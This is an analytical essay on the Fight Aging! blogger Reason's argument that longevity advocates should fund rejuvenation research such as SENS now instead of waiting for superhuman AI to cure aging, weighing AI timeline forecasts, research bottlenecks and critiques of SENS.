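# Reason of Fight Aging! on why longevity advocates should not wait for the singularity

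## Reason, Fight Aging! and the idea that AI will cure aging

Reason is the pseudonym of the founder and writer of Fight Aging!, a blog about the science of living longer and the campaign to fund it. Since the early 2000s, Reason has argued that people who want longer lives should fund medical research on aging now rather than count on advanced artificial intelligence to cure it. Reason's opponents in this argument are mostly allies. They also regard aging as a medical problem with a solution, and many are transhumanists, who hold that humans can and should use technology to overcome their natural limits. But they think people should first build machines smarter than themselves, which will then cure aging.

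### From a mailing list to a drug company

On July 6, 2001, Reason (2001) joined a thread called *life extension advocacy plans* on the Extropians mailing list, an e-mail forum for transhumanists. The thread was about the common fear that a longer life would only mean a longer decline, which participants named after Tithonus, who grows ever older and feebler in Greek myth. Reason asked for essays that answered this fear, then raised a different worry, that medicine might fix the rest of the body while the brain went on degrading. Reason recalled that some five years earlier, the question had been whether nanotechnology could replace living neurons with artificial ones in time. The replacement would have to be gradual, perhaps a neuron a minute, since swapping half a brain for a copy "sounds like killing yourself to me". No donor in 2001 could have funded such a therapy.

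In the same year Reason started a website with more practical aims, the Longevity Meme. Reason wrote in *To Live is to Change* (2011) of having had enough of only thinking about longevity science. Not being a biologist, Reason saw writing and advocacy as the sensible way to help. Fight Aging! followed in February 2004, with a launch notice that announced a group blog on science and activism. Reason closed the older site in 2011, explaining that the job had changed. Ten years earlier, advocates had mainly needed to persuade people to take the subject seriously, but now they could plausibly raise large sums for it. The post ended with a request for donations to the Methuselah Foundation or the SENS Foundation, two charities that supported the research.

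Reason founded Repair Biotechnologies with Bill Cherman in 2018 and is its chief executive. The company is developing a drug against atherosclerosis, the build-up of fatty plaque in blood vessels that leads to heart attacks and strokes. Reason described how the drug works in a May 2026 post, *An Update on Progress at Repair Biotechnologies*. Tiny fat particles carry genetic instructions to the liver, whose cells use them to make a protein that breaks down excess cholesterol. The liver then behaves as if it were short of cholesterol and draws more in from the rest of the body, including from plaque. No human trial has begun. Reason hoped to start one in mid-2027 if fundraising went well, according to the interview *Developing a Drug To Reverse Heart Disease*, from a few months before the post.

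Reason therefore has money in the field. Repair Biotechnologies describes its chief executive as an active angel investor in longevity companies, and the blog's account of its finances, last updated in 2023, lists eight organizations in which it has invested. Reason stands to gain if readers decide that rejuvenation research deserves more funding. This interest matters more for recent statements than for older ones. Reason wrote the two posts that argue most directly against waiting in 2007 and 2009, about a decade before the company existed, and was asking readers at the time to give to charities.

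### What transhumanists owe to longevity research

Reason's overview *Transhumanism and Healthy Life Extension* dates from November 1, 2001, according to Stolyarov's *Resources on Indefinite Life Extension* (2012), though the present text is an August 2013 revision. It introduces transhumanism as an extension of humanism, the philosophy of reason, individual rights and decent treatment of one's neighbors. Reason writes that humanists see everyone as being in the same boat and think people should behave accordingly, and that transhumanists agree but also want better boats. Transhumanists see antibiotics, vaccines and cell phones as early examples of technology extending human limits, and expect much larger ones.

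From there Reason thinks it "only natural" that transhumanists should support longevity science, because aging is a limit, it causes enormous suffering, and biotechnology may plausibly slow or reverse it in the coming decades. Hardly any transhumanist would dispute the goal. But someone can accept all of this and still believe that a dollar spent on AI brings the cure closer than a dollar spent on biology. To rule that out, Reason needs grounds for thinking that biologists can make progress with the tools they already have.

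### Repairing the damage

That comes from Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence, or SENS, a plan that the biomedical gerontologist Aubrey de Grey proposed in 2002. Senescence here means the rise in illness and death rates with age, which the plan aims to make negligible.

*Time to talk SENS* (2002) divides aging into three stages: metabolism, damage and pathology. Metabolism, the chemistry that keeps the body alive, also produces toxins that cause damage. The body cannot repair a small part of this damage, which accumulates over a lifetime and eventually drives the diseases of old age. Researchers could try to intervene at any stage. According to the paper, changing metabolism would postpone disease only modestly, because producing toxins is so integral to metabolism that a large reduction would require a fundamental redesign. Treating the diseases would leave the damage in place,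 so SENS targets the damage itself.

Fight Aging!'s *Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence* (2004), which Reason last revised in September 2015, describes seven kinds:

- the loss of cells in tissues such as the heart and parts of the brain;
- changes in telomeres, the caps on chromosomes, that allow cancers to grow;
- damage to the DNA of mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy;
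- chemical changes that spoil long-lived proteins outside cells, such as those in artery walls;
- senescent cells, which have stopped dividing but stay in the body and cause harm;
- junk outside cells, such as the amyloid that doctors find in Alzheimer's disease;
- junk inside long-lived cells.

The proposed repair for senescent cells is to destroy them. Researchers did this in normally aged mice in 2014 and 2015, and the animals' health improved. For mitochondrial damage, de Grey proposes putting spare copies of the mitochondrial genes in the cell's nucleus, so that the mutations remain but no longer matter. The SENS Research Foundation's *intro to sens research* includes all these approaches, describing therapies that may remove, repair, replace or render harmless the damage.

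The difference between repairing damage and slowing it matters most to people who are already old. A drug that halved the rate of new damage would leave a 70-year-old with the damage of the past 70 years. A repair therapy would remove some of that damage, which is why Reason calls the result rejuvenation. Metabolism would keep producing toxins, so patients would need the treatment periodically, which the SENS Research Foundation compares to servicing a car.

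SENS also reduces how much scientists have to understand, because if they can list the damage and remove each item, they do not need a full account of how metabolism produces it or how it leads to each disease. According to Reason's overview, the central point of SENS is that scientists already know "more than enough" to start on therapies. One argument for this is that biologists had found no new category of damage since the late 1980s, despite great progress in every part of biology. That is suggestive, but the categories are so broad that a new discovery can often fit into an old one. Even a complete list would not make the repairs easy. Reason still wrote confidently in *A Visual Introduction to SENS Rejuvenation Research* (2016) that aging "is exactly an accumulation of damage" and its consequences.

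### Longevity escape velocity

The first repair therapies would be imperfect, but de Grey argues that they need only keep people alive until better ones arrive. Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medical progress adds at least one year of remaining life expectancy per year.

Suppose a person can expect to live *R* more years, and progress adds *p* years to that figure annually. Living through a year uses up about one, so *R* changes by roughly *p* − 1 each year. (In real life tables, the yearly loss is slightly less than one, because survivors have already got past some risks.) If *p* is a quarter, someone with 20 years left runs out after about 27. If *p* is one, the person can still expect 20 more years each year, and above one the figure grows, though accidents would still kill people. In a 2007 talk, which Reason covered on a Fight Aging! archive page headed *On Bioengineered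 Bladders* (2007), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil put the actual rise in average life expectancy at about three months a year. Even that figure overstates progress toward escape velocity, which depends on what medicine does for the old, because a population's average can also rise when fewer young people die.

In *Escape Velocity* (2004), de Grey discussed a radio debate between the biologist David Sinclair and the bioethicist Leon Kass. Sinclair thought medicine might extend human life by a modest amount, say 30%. Kass feared a much larger extension, arguing that modest success in science tends to lead to unexpected advances. De Grey agreed with Kass's argument but wanted the larger extension.

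If such a threshold exists, a person who dies the year before the therapies arrive may miss centuries of life that someone who survives until then may gain. Reason said something close to this in the 2026 interview, on hearing that treatments were only a matter of when: "that's a rather crucial matter if you're 82". The point can support either side, because it makes delay terrible but also makes anything that might bring the date forward by decades, including AI, very attractive.

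### The singularity and the AI-first view

Some of the disagreement comes from how loosely people use the word "singularity". According to the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, its meanings range from a period of rapid change to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist, sorted the discussion into three schools. The first, which includes Kurzweil, expects technology in general to accelerate. The second holds that nobody can predict what happens after smarter-than-human minds arrive, and the third that an intelligent machine would improve itself repeatedly. Two senses are enough for discussing aging. The broad sense is a period of extremely fast technological change, in which medicine would presumably speed up too. The narrow sense is the arrival of minds that surpass ours, which might then cure aging.

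The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge is a leading proponent of the narrow sense. In the talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), Vinge defined the singularity as creating, or becoming, creatures that surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension. The world after that would be as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm". Vinge thought this was the most likely future, barring catastrophe, but used the talk to plan for a world without it, and recommended research on extending life in most of the scenarios discussed. Vinge argued that people who had lived for centuries, and expected to live for centuries more, would naturally think long term. So even someone who believes in the singularity could support longevity research in case the singularity doesn't happen.

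The AI-first view is that the fastest way to cure aging is to build strong AI, meaning AI with general intelligence at or above the human level, so effort should go there first. Reason gave a fair summary of the argument in *The Singularity's Time in the Sun* (2009). It holds that controlling and repairing the damage of aging is fundamentally an information-processing problem, that an AI able to redesign itself would soon be better at such problems than any human, and that on present trends people now alive would see it built. On dw2blog, the futurist David Wood describes the pessimism about biology that often accompanies this view. According to that argument, decades of work have produced almost nothing of practical use, and calorie restriction, known since the 1930s, is still the best way to lengthen the lives of ordinary middle-aged laboratory mice, because metabolism is too complicated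 for human scientists to work out unaided. Wood himself prefers a third option, which is to extend existing biotechnology and AI without building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human experts in nearly every field.

The AI-first view and SENS differ on whether curing aging requires understanding metabolism. If it does, the AI-first view has a strong case, but if removing the damage is enough, metabolism's complexity matters much less.

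In the 2009 post, Reason grants that nothing in physics prevents the AI-first scenario and that such machines seem inevitable in the long term. Reason objected to the complacency the scenario encourages, the feeling that nobody has to act because the future will take care of itself. Reason pointed out that plenty of large projects, such as irrigating the Sahara, have been feasible for decades without anyone carrying them out. This is a good answer to people who merely wait, but it has less force against someone who is working on AI in order to cure aging.

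### "On a conveyor belt"

Reason had made the point more briefly two years earlier in *Radical Life Extension and the Singularity*, which the *Longevity Meme Newsletter* of July 16, 2007 dates to July 13. Most of the post quotes the transhumanist blogger Michael Anissimov, who expected people to live to 100, 200, 300 and beyond, but thought this had "very little, if anything" to do with the singularity. He compared the connection loosely to that between house mice and raccoons, which both live near people. Reason agreed, provided that "singularity" kept its "older, more useful definition relating to information and intelligence". Reason added that longer lives are not guaranteed, because the future "doesn't arrive on a conveyor belt" and people get the one they want only by working together to make it real.

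Anissimov is right that longer lives and superhuman machines are distinct concepts, since either could come without the other. But superhuman machines could still lead to longer lives, so the distinction alone is not a reason to wait or not to wait.

In the same newsletter, Reason recommends a kind of waiting. A researcher had asked for suggestions of supplements and drugs to test on mice, and Reason doubted that the work was worth much. Reason argued that in a few decades computers would simulate mice cheaply and test millions of compounds a year, so it was better to develop repair technologies now than to test a few thousand compounds. An AI-first transhumanist could make the same argument for putting off work on repair. Reason can resist that argument only if repair differs from screening compounds in that its targets are already known and the work mainly needs funding.

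The case against waiting therefore depends on three claims that the 2007 post does not argue for. The first is that the singularity would come later than its promoters said; otherwise, waiting would do little harm. The second is that rejuvenation research is held back more by a lack of money than by a lack of better tools; otherwise, donations now would achieve little. The third is that transhumanists should put preventing deaths from aging ahead of other priorities, such as reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's future).

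## Why Reason expected the singularity later than Kurzweil did

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil predicted that machines would match human intelligence by 2029, a date he had first given in 1999, and that the singularity would come in 2045. In a review posted on September 22, 2005, Reason disputed the dates but very little else.

In *Reading "The Singularity is Near"* (2005), Reason called the kind of future Kurzweil described "something of a foregone conclusion". Barring catastrophe, people would reverse-engineer the brain and improve on it, merge with their machines, and build AI that improved itself. They would also live far longer, since nothing in known physics rules out tiny machines that repair or replace every cell in the body. But Reason doubted whether people alive in 2005 would live long enough to see any of it.

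Kurzweil's dates rest on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the idea that technology progresses exponentially. In *Kurzweil's Law* (2005), a talk he gave the day after the review, he said the rate of progress doubles about every ten years. Reason agreed that progress was exponential, but thought Kurzweil had underestimated how hard complexity is to manage and how slowly people work together.

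### Complexity

Reason had already made the point about complexity in a slightly earlier Fight Aging! post, *Kurzweil's Predictions, Complexity Management and the Future of Healthy Life Extension*. The post begins with the economist Arnold Kling, who had looked at which predictions were too cautious and which were too optimistic. Kling found that technology had advanced least on open-ended problems that required the machine to adapt: "we can construct tools, but we cannot construct agents".

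Reason thought the slow progress of AI reflected a wider mistake. Some nanotechnology writers in the 1990s had realized that making millions of tiny robots would be easier than controlling them, and Reason thought human cells posed the same problem. Medicine could still make progress in 2005 because doctors did not have to control cells in detail. In a stem cell treatment, researchers carry out a fairly simple procedure, and the cells then regenerate tissue through processes nobody can fully monitor. Reason called such procedures "keys to complexity" and thought science was largely the search for them.

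Replacing the body's biochemical systems with artificial ones is much harder, because engineers would have to provide all the control that cells now provide for themselves. Reason called this "a very large leap". The same reasoning favors SENS, whose therapies remove damage and leave the rest of the body's systems running. But it can't be used to predict a date, and although people's past underestimates of the difficulty of AI are a reason to expect some delay, they don't show how long it would be.

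### The minimum length of a research cycle

Computers and telecommunications had improved enormously by 2005, but Reason saw little improvement in how well large groups of people cooperated. Reason had taken part in attempts to use technology to make big organizations more efficient, and was unimpressed by the results.

The review therefore proposes that research and business cycles involving "standard-issue humans" have a minimum length. People have to meet, make decisions and raise money, and funders of expensive projects are cautious and take longer. Better technology makes each attempt cheaper, so more groups can try at once and one is more likely to succeed in the first round. Some people will also take the risk of building on unfinished work. But each round still takes about as long as before.

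Parallel attempts don't help when each step depends on the one before. Suppose a therapy needs three rounds of work, each building on the results of the last and taking at least four years. The therapy will take at least 12 years, however many laboratories work on it.

Two readers of the review on Fight Aging! replied that organizations innovate too. Unifex argued that if organization was the bottleneck, anyone who found a better structure had a huge opportunity, and cited Google's competition with Microsoft and Celera's with the Human Genome Project. KirkH pointed to a surge in American output per hour that Alan Greenspan, then head of the Federal Reserve, had described in 2002.

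Output per hour is weak evidence here because Reason already expected work to get cheaper. Unifex's examples are better because they suggest that a well-organized newcomer can beat an established institution. They show that many organizations are slower than they need to be, but there may still be a minimum time that even the best cannot beat. Reason never estimated that minimum, so the claim is hard to refute or use in a forecast.

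### "A decade or two"

From these limits and the slow progress of AI, Reason concluded that Kurzweil was "optimistic by at least a decade or two". Reason did not calculate this figure. It is a modest correction on Kurzweil's own assumptions. If the rate of progress doubles every ten years, total progress does too, so a problem twice as hard as Kurzweil thought would take only ten years longer, and one four times as hard would take 20 years longer. A minimum cycle length could cause a longer delay, because it might stop the rate from doubling.

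Reason also conceded that neither limit is permanent. If intelligence is the capacity to deal with complexity, then smarter machines or enhanced people could manage complexity directly, without searching for keys, and could shorten cycles that are long only because human workers are slow. Reason's limits therefore mainly delay the arrival of strong AI, and have much less bearing on how fast medicine would advance afterwards. Kurzweil expected the singularity to unfold over about a decade. He rejected a "hard takeoff", in which AI improves itself within hours or days, on much the same grounds that Reason gave against his dates.

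A delay of a decade or two matters little in the history of technology, but it could determine whether someone lives to see the singularity. Someone who was 45 in 2005 would be 85 in 2045, and might well live to see Kurzweil's singularity. A decade or two later, the same person would be 95 to 105, and very probably dead. Reason therefore wanted to tackle aging first, and hoped in the complexity post, much as de Grey did, that early repair therapies would be stepping stones to better ones. Kurzweil has a similar plan, though he and Reason disagree about how long people will have to wait. In the book extract *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil. Here's how* (2024), Kurzweil expects the drugs of the 2020s to keep people alive until the medical nanorobots of the 2030s.

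The minimum cycle also applies to rejuvenation research. Biologists have to meet, decide and raise money too, so the argument cannot show that they will cure aging before somebody builds strong AI. It is still a good reason not to wait, because if work cannot go faster than a certain pace, people can finish sooner only by starting sooner.

### AI has come faster than Reason expected

Reason did not name a year for human-level AI, but adding a decade or two to Kurzweil's 2029 gives roughly 2039 to 2049, which now looks too late.

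Kling's line about tools and agents has not held up. AI agents transformed coding in the year to July 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), and may do the same for scientific research. Developers trained very large networks on very large amounts of data, without having to reverse-engineer the brain first. The training procedure is fairly simple, but nobody fully understands its results. This resembles the stem cell example, and AI developers seem to have found the kind of key to complexity that Reason described.

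In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI down. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without it. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would make Kurzweil's 2029 date slightly late.

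Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI. METR thinks the AI company Anthropic is now making progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of the forecasters' models had given an effect that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

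The model was so wrong in August that its November results deserve some caution. Lifland and colleagues warn that they wrote quickly and may have made errors, though they doubt that these undermine the main conclusions. The group has also erred in the other direction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the pace in their earlier scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%.

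The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also now expects advanced AI sooner. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel hosted, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and a chance of around 20% that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures forecasters, puts that chance above 50%. Erdil doubts that AI can keep speeding up AI research for long on a fixed supply of computing power and data.

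Erdil's 2040 forecast falls just inside Reason's range, but it is for full automation, a more demanding standard than Kurzweil's, which is a machine that can do any cognitive task an intelligent human can. So even the slower of these forecasts gives Reason's little support. Reason's forecast is 21 years old, though, and doesn't show what Reason thinks of present AI.

### Kurzweil's date for escape velocity keeps moving

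Kurzweil's predictions have done less well on aging. In a 2013 newspaper interview, which Reason quoted in Fight Aging!'s *A Look at Some of Ray Kurzweil's Predictions on Longevity*, he said that baby boomers could make it if they hung on for another 15 years, until escape velocity arrived in about 2028. Reason thought Kurzweil was "a few decades on the early side", a longer delay than he had estimated in 2005, and attributed the delay to persuasion and fundraising. A commenter complained that Kurzweil had given the same 15-year figure more than five years earlier, so escape velocity was "ALWAYS 15 years away".

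Over 13 years, Kurzweil's date has slipped by four years, to 2032, and the remaining wait has fallen from 15 years to six. Most of the slippage is recent. In 2024 he gave "around 2030" in a book and, in a talk quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), 2029 for people who are diligent about their health. By June 2026 he was giving 2032, in an interview quoted in The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?* (2026). Since 2024, the date has therefore receded about as fast as time has passed. Kurzweil has also given a range of 2029 to 2035, in Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*. The 2032 date is well within that range, and it is too early to say that he has missed.

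Kurzweil's figures for medical progress suggest a much later date. He estimated the yearly gain in life expectancy at about three months in 2007, and Business Today gives his 2026 estimate as about five. If the gain keeps growing at the same percentage rate, it will reach 12 months in about 2059. This is a rough calculation, since the two figures may not measure quite the same thing, and Kurzweil expects AI to make the gain grow far faster. But it shows how much the 2032 date depends on AI.

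Biologists have not yet seen a speed-up on that scale. Most rejuvenation work is still in cells, animals or preliminary human studies (Gefen, 2026, *'By 2032, we will defeat aging'*), and much of it targets a particular disease of old age. One of the most advanced efforts is a trial that the Boston company Life Biosciences planned for 2026. It uses partial reprogramming, which tries to return cells to a younger state, but only to treat optic nerve damage.

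### More ideas than anyone can test

The best evidence on whether AI shortens research cycles comes from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The researchers analyzed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, inventoried more than 2,600 specialized scientific models, and surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average, and put most of that time back into research.

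About 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. About 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses than before, and about 25% had a smaller one. Codreanu told Scientific American, in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026), that 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its work.

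This is close to what Reason predicted. Ideas have become easier to generate, so scientists have more of them, and the ideas then wait in a queue. The survey relies on scientists' self-reports, and Hall notes that recruiting them through online panels may have brought in too many frequent AI users. It also did not measure how long a full research cycle takes. But Google sells AI, so it has no obvious interest in exaggerating the bottleneck.

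Reason blamed meetings, fundraising and decisions, but these scientists mostly point to the physical work of testing. Mathematicians can check a proof against formal rules, but to check a prediction about a protein, biologists have to make the protein and try it in a living system. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built entirely virtual automated laboratories, told Hall that real-world automation is still limited, mostly to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder. Smarter AI might do away with the meetings quite quickly, but experiments on mice would still take time.

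Testing a treatment in people takes longer than testing it in mice. Researchers usually test a new drug for safety in a few people, then look for signs that it works, then compare it with existing treatment or a placebo in a larger group. Getting a treatment from the laboratory to patients often takes more than a decade, according to Business Today, though part of that is discovery, which AI can shorten. Reason's company, founded in 2018, hopes to begin its first human trial in 2027. If AI designed a perfect rejuvenation drug in 2028, Kurzweil's date would leave four years for all of its trials. A trial designed to show that a drug extends life has to continue until enough of the participants have died.

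Kurzweil's answer is to simulate the patients, and he told his 2026 interviewer that trials on "simulated humans" would be happening by 2030. He was more careful in his 2024 book, where he promised only "some key safety and efficacy data" in hours instead of years, and expected both legitimate worries about safety and resistance from bureaucrats. A simulator that regulators could trust with a new kind of drug would also need records of how real people respond to such drugs, and those records come from trials. The trials that researchers run now could therefore help shorten later ones, which is another reason to start them before the simulators exist.

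## Whether rejuvenation research lacks money or better tools

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wants to end aging as much as Reason does, but thinks strong AI should come first. In an article for the transhumanist *h+ Magazine*, he wrote that some scientists hoped to patch up the body without fully understanding it, while others wanted to understand it first. He thought either approach was almost certain to succeed eventually. He saw funding and experimental technology as obstacles, but had become convinced that the most severe limit was "the human mind itself".

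Reason quoted the passage in August 2010, in Fight Aging!'s *Artificial Intelligence and Engineered Longevity*, and replied that "money is the real issue, not technology". Reason argued that biologists could develop every SENS therapy by extending existing biotechnology, and with full funding could have meaningful therapies in 20 to 30 years. Strong AI would make research faster and better, but it was also a few decades away, so at best the first rejuvenation therapies and the first real AIs would arrive at about the same time.

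Reason compared SENS with regenerative medicine, which replaces lost cells and tissues. That field had money and enthusiasm, and Reason expected its doctors to be growing organs to order by the 2030s even if AI made no progress. The comparison now looks less helpful to Reason's case, because the field is still a long way from growing whole organs despite its money. The 2030s have not started yet, but in Fight Aging!'s *A Look Back at 2025* (2025), Reason described "slow progress" in engineering thin patches of heart tissue.

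### A billion dollars and ten years

In March 2013, Reason wrote in Fight Aging!'s *Why Prioritize SENS Research for Human Longevity?* that estimates for a crash program to carry out SENS in laboratory mice were around a billion dollars and ten years. A billion dollars was also roughly the yearly budget of the National Institute on Aging, the main American government funder in the field. Reason expected the first therapies to double an old mouse's remaining life expectancy, with smaller gains from repeated treatment.

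Reason compared this with research on sirtuins, proteins involved in the body's response to eating less. That research had probably also cost about a billion dollars over the previous decade, and Reason thought it had produced some knowledge of metabolism and "basically nothing" else. Even a perfect sirtuin drug would only slow aging, and modestly. Finding out whether SENS was right would be cheap by comparison, so Reason concluded that its expected value was much greater.

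Expected value depends on both the chance of success and the size of the payoff, and Reason did not estimate that chance or compare SENS with AI in the post. A reader named Yosarian objected that a drug that slowed aging even slightly could come soon, and that it would bring SENS far more money by proving that people can change how they age. The sirtuin example also shows that spending a billion dollars can achieve very little. Reason attributes this to scientists choosing the wrong target, but they presumably thought it was the right one.

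A month later, in the Fight Aging! post about Kurzweil's predictions, Reason wrote that the first repair technologies could arrive within two decades, but that the few scientists who wanted to build them would probably spend those decades on groundwork, prototypes and persuasion. With hundreds of millions of dollars, they could "leap ahead twenty years". Another Fight Aging! post, *What's Really Delaying the Defeat of Aging?*, puts the funding needed for the fastest possible progress at a hundred times the millions then going to SENS and similar work.

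Reason thought that rejuvenation research had first lacked tools, and that money became the limit only later. Fight Aging!'s *Is it Different this Time Around?*, from about early 2015, discusses the futurists of the 1970s, who were confident about their own longevity and had mostly died since. Nobody could have estimated the cost of SENS in the 1970s, because scientists would first have had to build the tools needed to make its tools. Reason thought that biology had since crossed a threshold, because a graduate student could now do in a few weekends what would once have strained the country's largest laboratory. With enough funding, escape velocity might be 20 years away. The estimate for mice was still a billion dollars and ten years.

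By July 2023, Reason was making a weaker claim. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Towards Rejuvenation as a Matter of Investment* (2023) quotes the longevity writer Andrew Steele, who thinks people should measure the distance to a cure in investment rather than years. Reason agreed that the field had too little money, but repeated the 2005 point that research cycles have a minimum length. Reason also accepted that even well-funded groups would usually need more than a decade to bring a therapy to patients.

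### Which route is faster

The 2010 reply compares how long two routes to rejuvenation therapies would take. Direct research would take *R* years to produce them. The AI-first route would take *A* years to build strong AI, then *D* years for the AI to develop therapies and get them to patients. AI first is faster if *A* + *D* is less than *R*.

As an illustration, if *R* is 25, the middle of Reason's range, *A* is also 25 and *D* is ten, AI first takes 35 years, ten more than *R*. When *A* equals *R*, as Reason thought it roughly did, AI first takes *D* years longer, so Reason did not have to work out how good the AI would be at biology.

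Reason explained the long *A* in Fight Aging!'s *A Conversation with Aubrey de Grey on Aging and AI* (June 2011). Reason thought the first strong AI would most likely come from simulating a human brain, and that the hardware for this would only just be emerging in about 2031. Until then, Reason expected little more than gradual improvement in expert systems, programs that apply specialist knowledge, but AI has developed very differently.

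If *A* is instead two, in line with the shorter forecasts made in 2026, AI first takes 12 years and is 13 years faster. It would still be faster with any *D* below 23. If *A* is 14, close to Erdil's median date of 2040, AI first is faster by only one year, which is too small a difference to be meaningful with numbers this rough.

If *A* is short, it is hard to argue that biologists working without strong AI would achieve rejuvenation first. But *D* then makes up ten of the 12 years' wait, so the earlier arrival of strong AI could save at most two years. If scientists started now on the experiments, data and trials that the AI would need, and this cut *D* from ten years to seven, the wait would fall to nine years.

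AI companies already spend so much that a donor could hardly make strong AI arrive sooner, but the same donation might pay for a whole experiment on aging. Moving even a small share of AI spending to aging research would multiply the budget for aging research. The extra money would surely help, but progress would probably increase much less than the budget, because there would be too few trained people to use a sudden increase well and some of the money would go to the wrong targets, as happened with sirtuins.

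### Experiments and data

The length of *D* would depend partly on how much an AI could work out from what scientists already know. In the 2011 interview, Goertzel asked de Grey whether an AI about as intelligent as a great human scientist, but able to hold every biological dataset in its memory, could bring escape velocity within five or ten years.

De Grey thought this highly unlikely if the AI only analyzed existing knowledge, and believed it would have to do experiments. He gave the example of somatic gene therapy, which changes genes in a patient's existing cells. SENS needed much more effective versions than anyone had, and he expected developing them to take a lot of trial and error. He was still "all for" building such an AI, partly because he might be wrong and partly because even a small speed-up would save many lives.

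Even Goertzel's imagined AI would spend much of its time waiting for results. But de Grey also said that SENS lacked a tool, better gene therapy, so the choice between money and technology was less clear than Reason made it seem in 2010. Reason could reply that getting better gene therapy takes money. If the therapy is hard enough to invent, though, a smarter inventor might help more than a larger budget.

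Wood (2024) argues in *Solving aging* that somebody will have to create a large collection of data on treatments that repair the damage of aging before an AI can solve the problem. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from the Protein Data Bank, a collection of measured protein structures that scientists had been building since 1971. Nobody has a comparable collection for treatments that repair the damage of aging.

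Wood considered a counterexample, AlphaGo Zero. Its predecessor learned the board game Go partly from human games, but AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, played itself 4.9 million times in three days, and became much stronger. Wood doubts that a medical AI could do the same, because some facts cannot be deduced. Somebody has to look to find out how many planets the solar system has or which genes are on which chromosome. AlphaGo Zero also had a perfect simulator, since the rules of Go determine the result of every move, and biologists have nothing like this for the human body.

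AI developers have had fast feedback as well. A person can judge a chatbot's answer in seconds, but it may take years to find out whether a treatment for aging worked. Tests in short-lived animals are quicker, but their results may mislead. In Fight Aging!'s *A Baby and Bathwater Argument for Geroscience Research and Development*, Reason notes that the early treatments that slowed aging in short-lived species do not meaningfully extend life in long-lived ones. These treatments mostly work through the body's response to scarce food. A season of famine is a large part of a mouse's life, so mice evolved the ability to live longer to outlast it, but humans had no need to.

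Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that more intelligence does not help when the data are missing. But in an essay that Wood quotes, he argues that people should think of AI as a virtual biologist that designs and runs experiments, by controlling laboratory robots or telling people what to do. He predicts that this could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10.

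Amodei has also speculated that clinical trials will take about one year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, replies that a lack of intelligence is rarely the biggest barrier. Trial organizers have to recruit patients at many sites, satisfy unclear regulations and ship fragile samples. A passage excerpted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2026) describes aging as the extreme case, with trials that could last decades.

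Both the direct route and the AI-first route have to end in trials, so slow trials don't make the direct route faster if they take equally long in either case. They are still a reason to start early. Wood, who is on the leadership team of a foundation that tests treatments in mice, wants researchers to use the results to train AI.

### The scientific case against SENS

Reason's case also requires SENS to be roughly right. Bret Weinstein, then a doctoral student in evolutionary biology, denied that it is, arguing in *Stop Making SENS* that its list of damage is incomplete. Which genes a cell uses depends partly on information from its neighbors about its position, and he thought tissues gradually lose this information, with no way to restore it. He also thought the brain would run out of room for memories in a life of several centuries.

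Two of his arguments come from evolution. One is that some genes help the young and harm the old, so removing the harm may also remove the benefit. The other is that evolution tends to bring on different kinds of decline at about the same time, so repairing any one of them would add little to the maximum lifespan.

The argument about memory does not matter much at present, because an 82-year-old who might live to 120 does not need room for 500 years of memories. Repair therapies may get around the trade-off between youth and age, since doctors could leave a gene alone and periodically clear away the damage it causes. The other two arguments are harder to answer. If tissues lose information that nobody can restore, SENS has a gap, and if the causes of decline overlap, even a very good therapy for one may look disappointing by itself.

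De Grey has heard a milder version of this criticism from effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many of them told him that scientists understand aging too poorly for his foundation's spending to be better than random. He replied that scientists understand what aging is, and in general how to treat it, well enough that money has a good chance of making a large difference. His reply is a judgment about research nobody has done yet, and the best test of it is what happened when funding did become available.

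### What the money has bought

SENS has never had close to a billion dollars. De Grey's foundation received about $7 million in 2017, most of it from four cryptocurrency donations, according to the interview in Fight Aging!'s *Aubrey de Grey on the Dawn of the Era of Human Rejuvenation* (April 2019). A later campaign by the cryptocurrency promoter Richard Heart raised more than £20 million within days. Chace's *Not proper science* reported that this was four times the foundation's annual budget, but it was only a few percent of the price Reason had given. So nobody has tested the forecast that full funding would produce therapies in 20 to 30 years.

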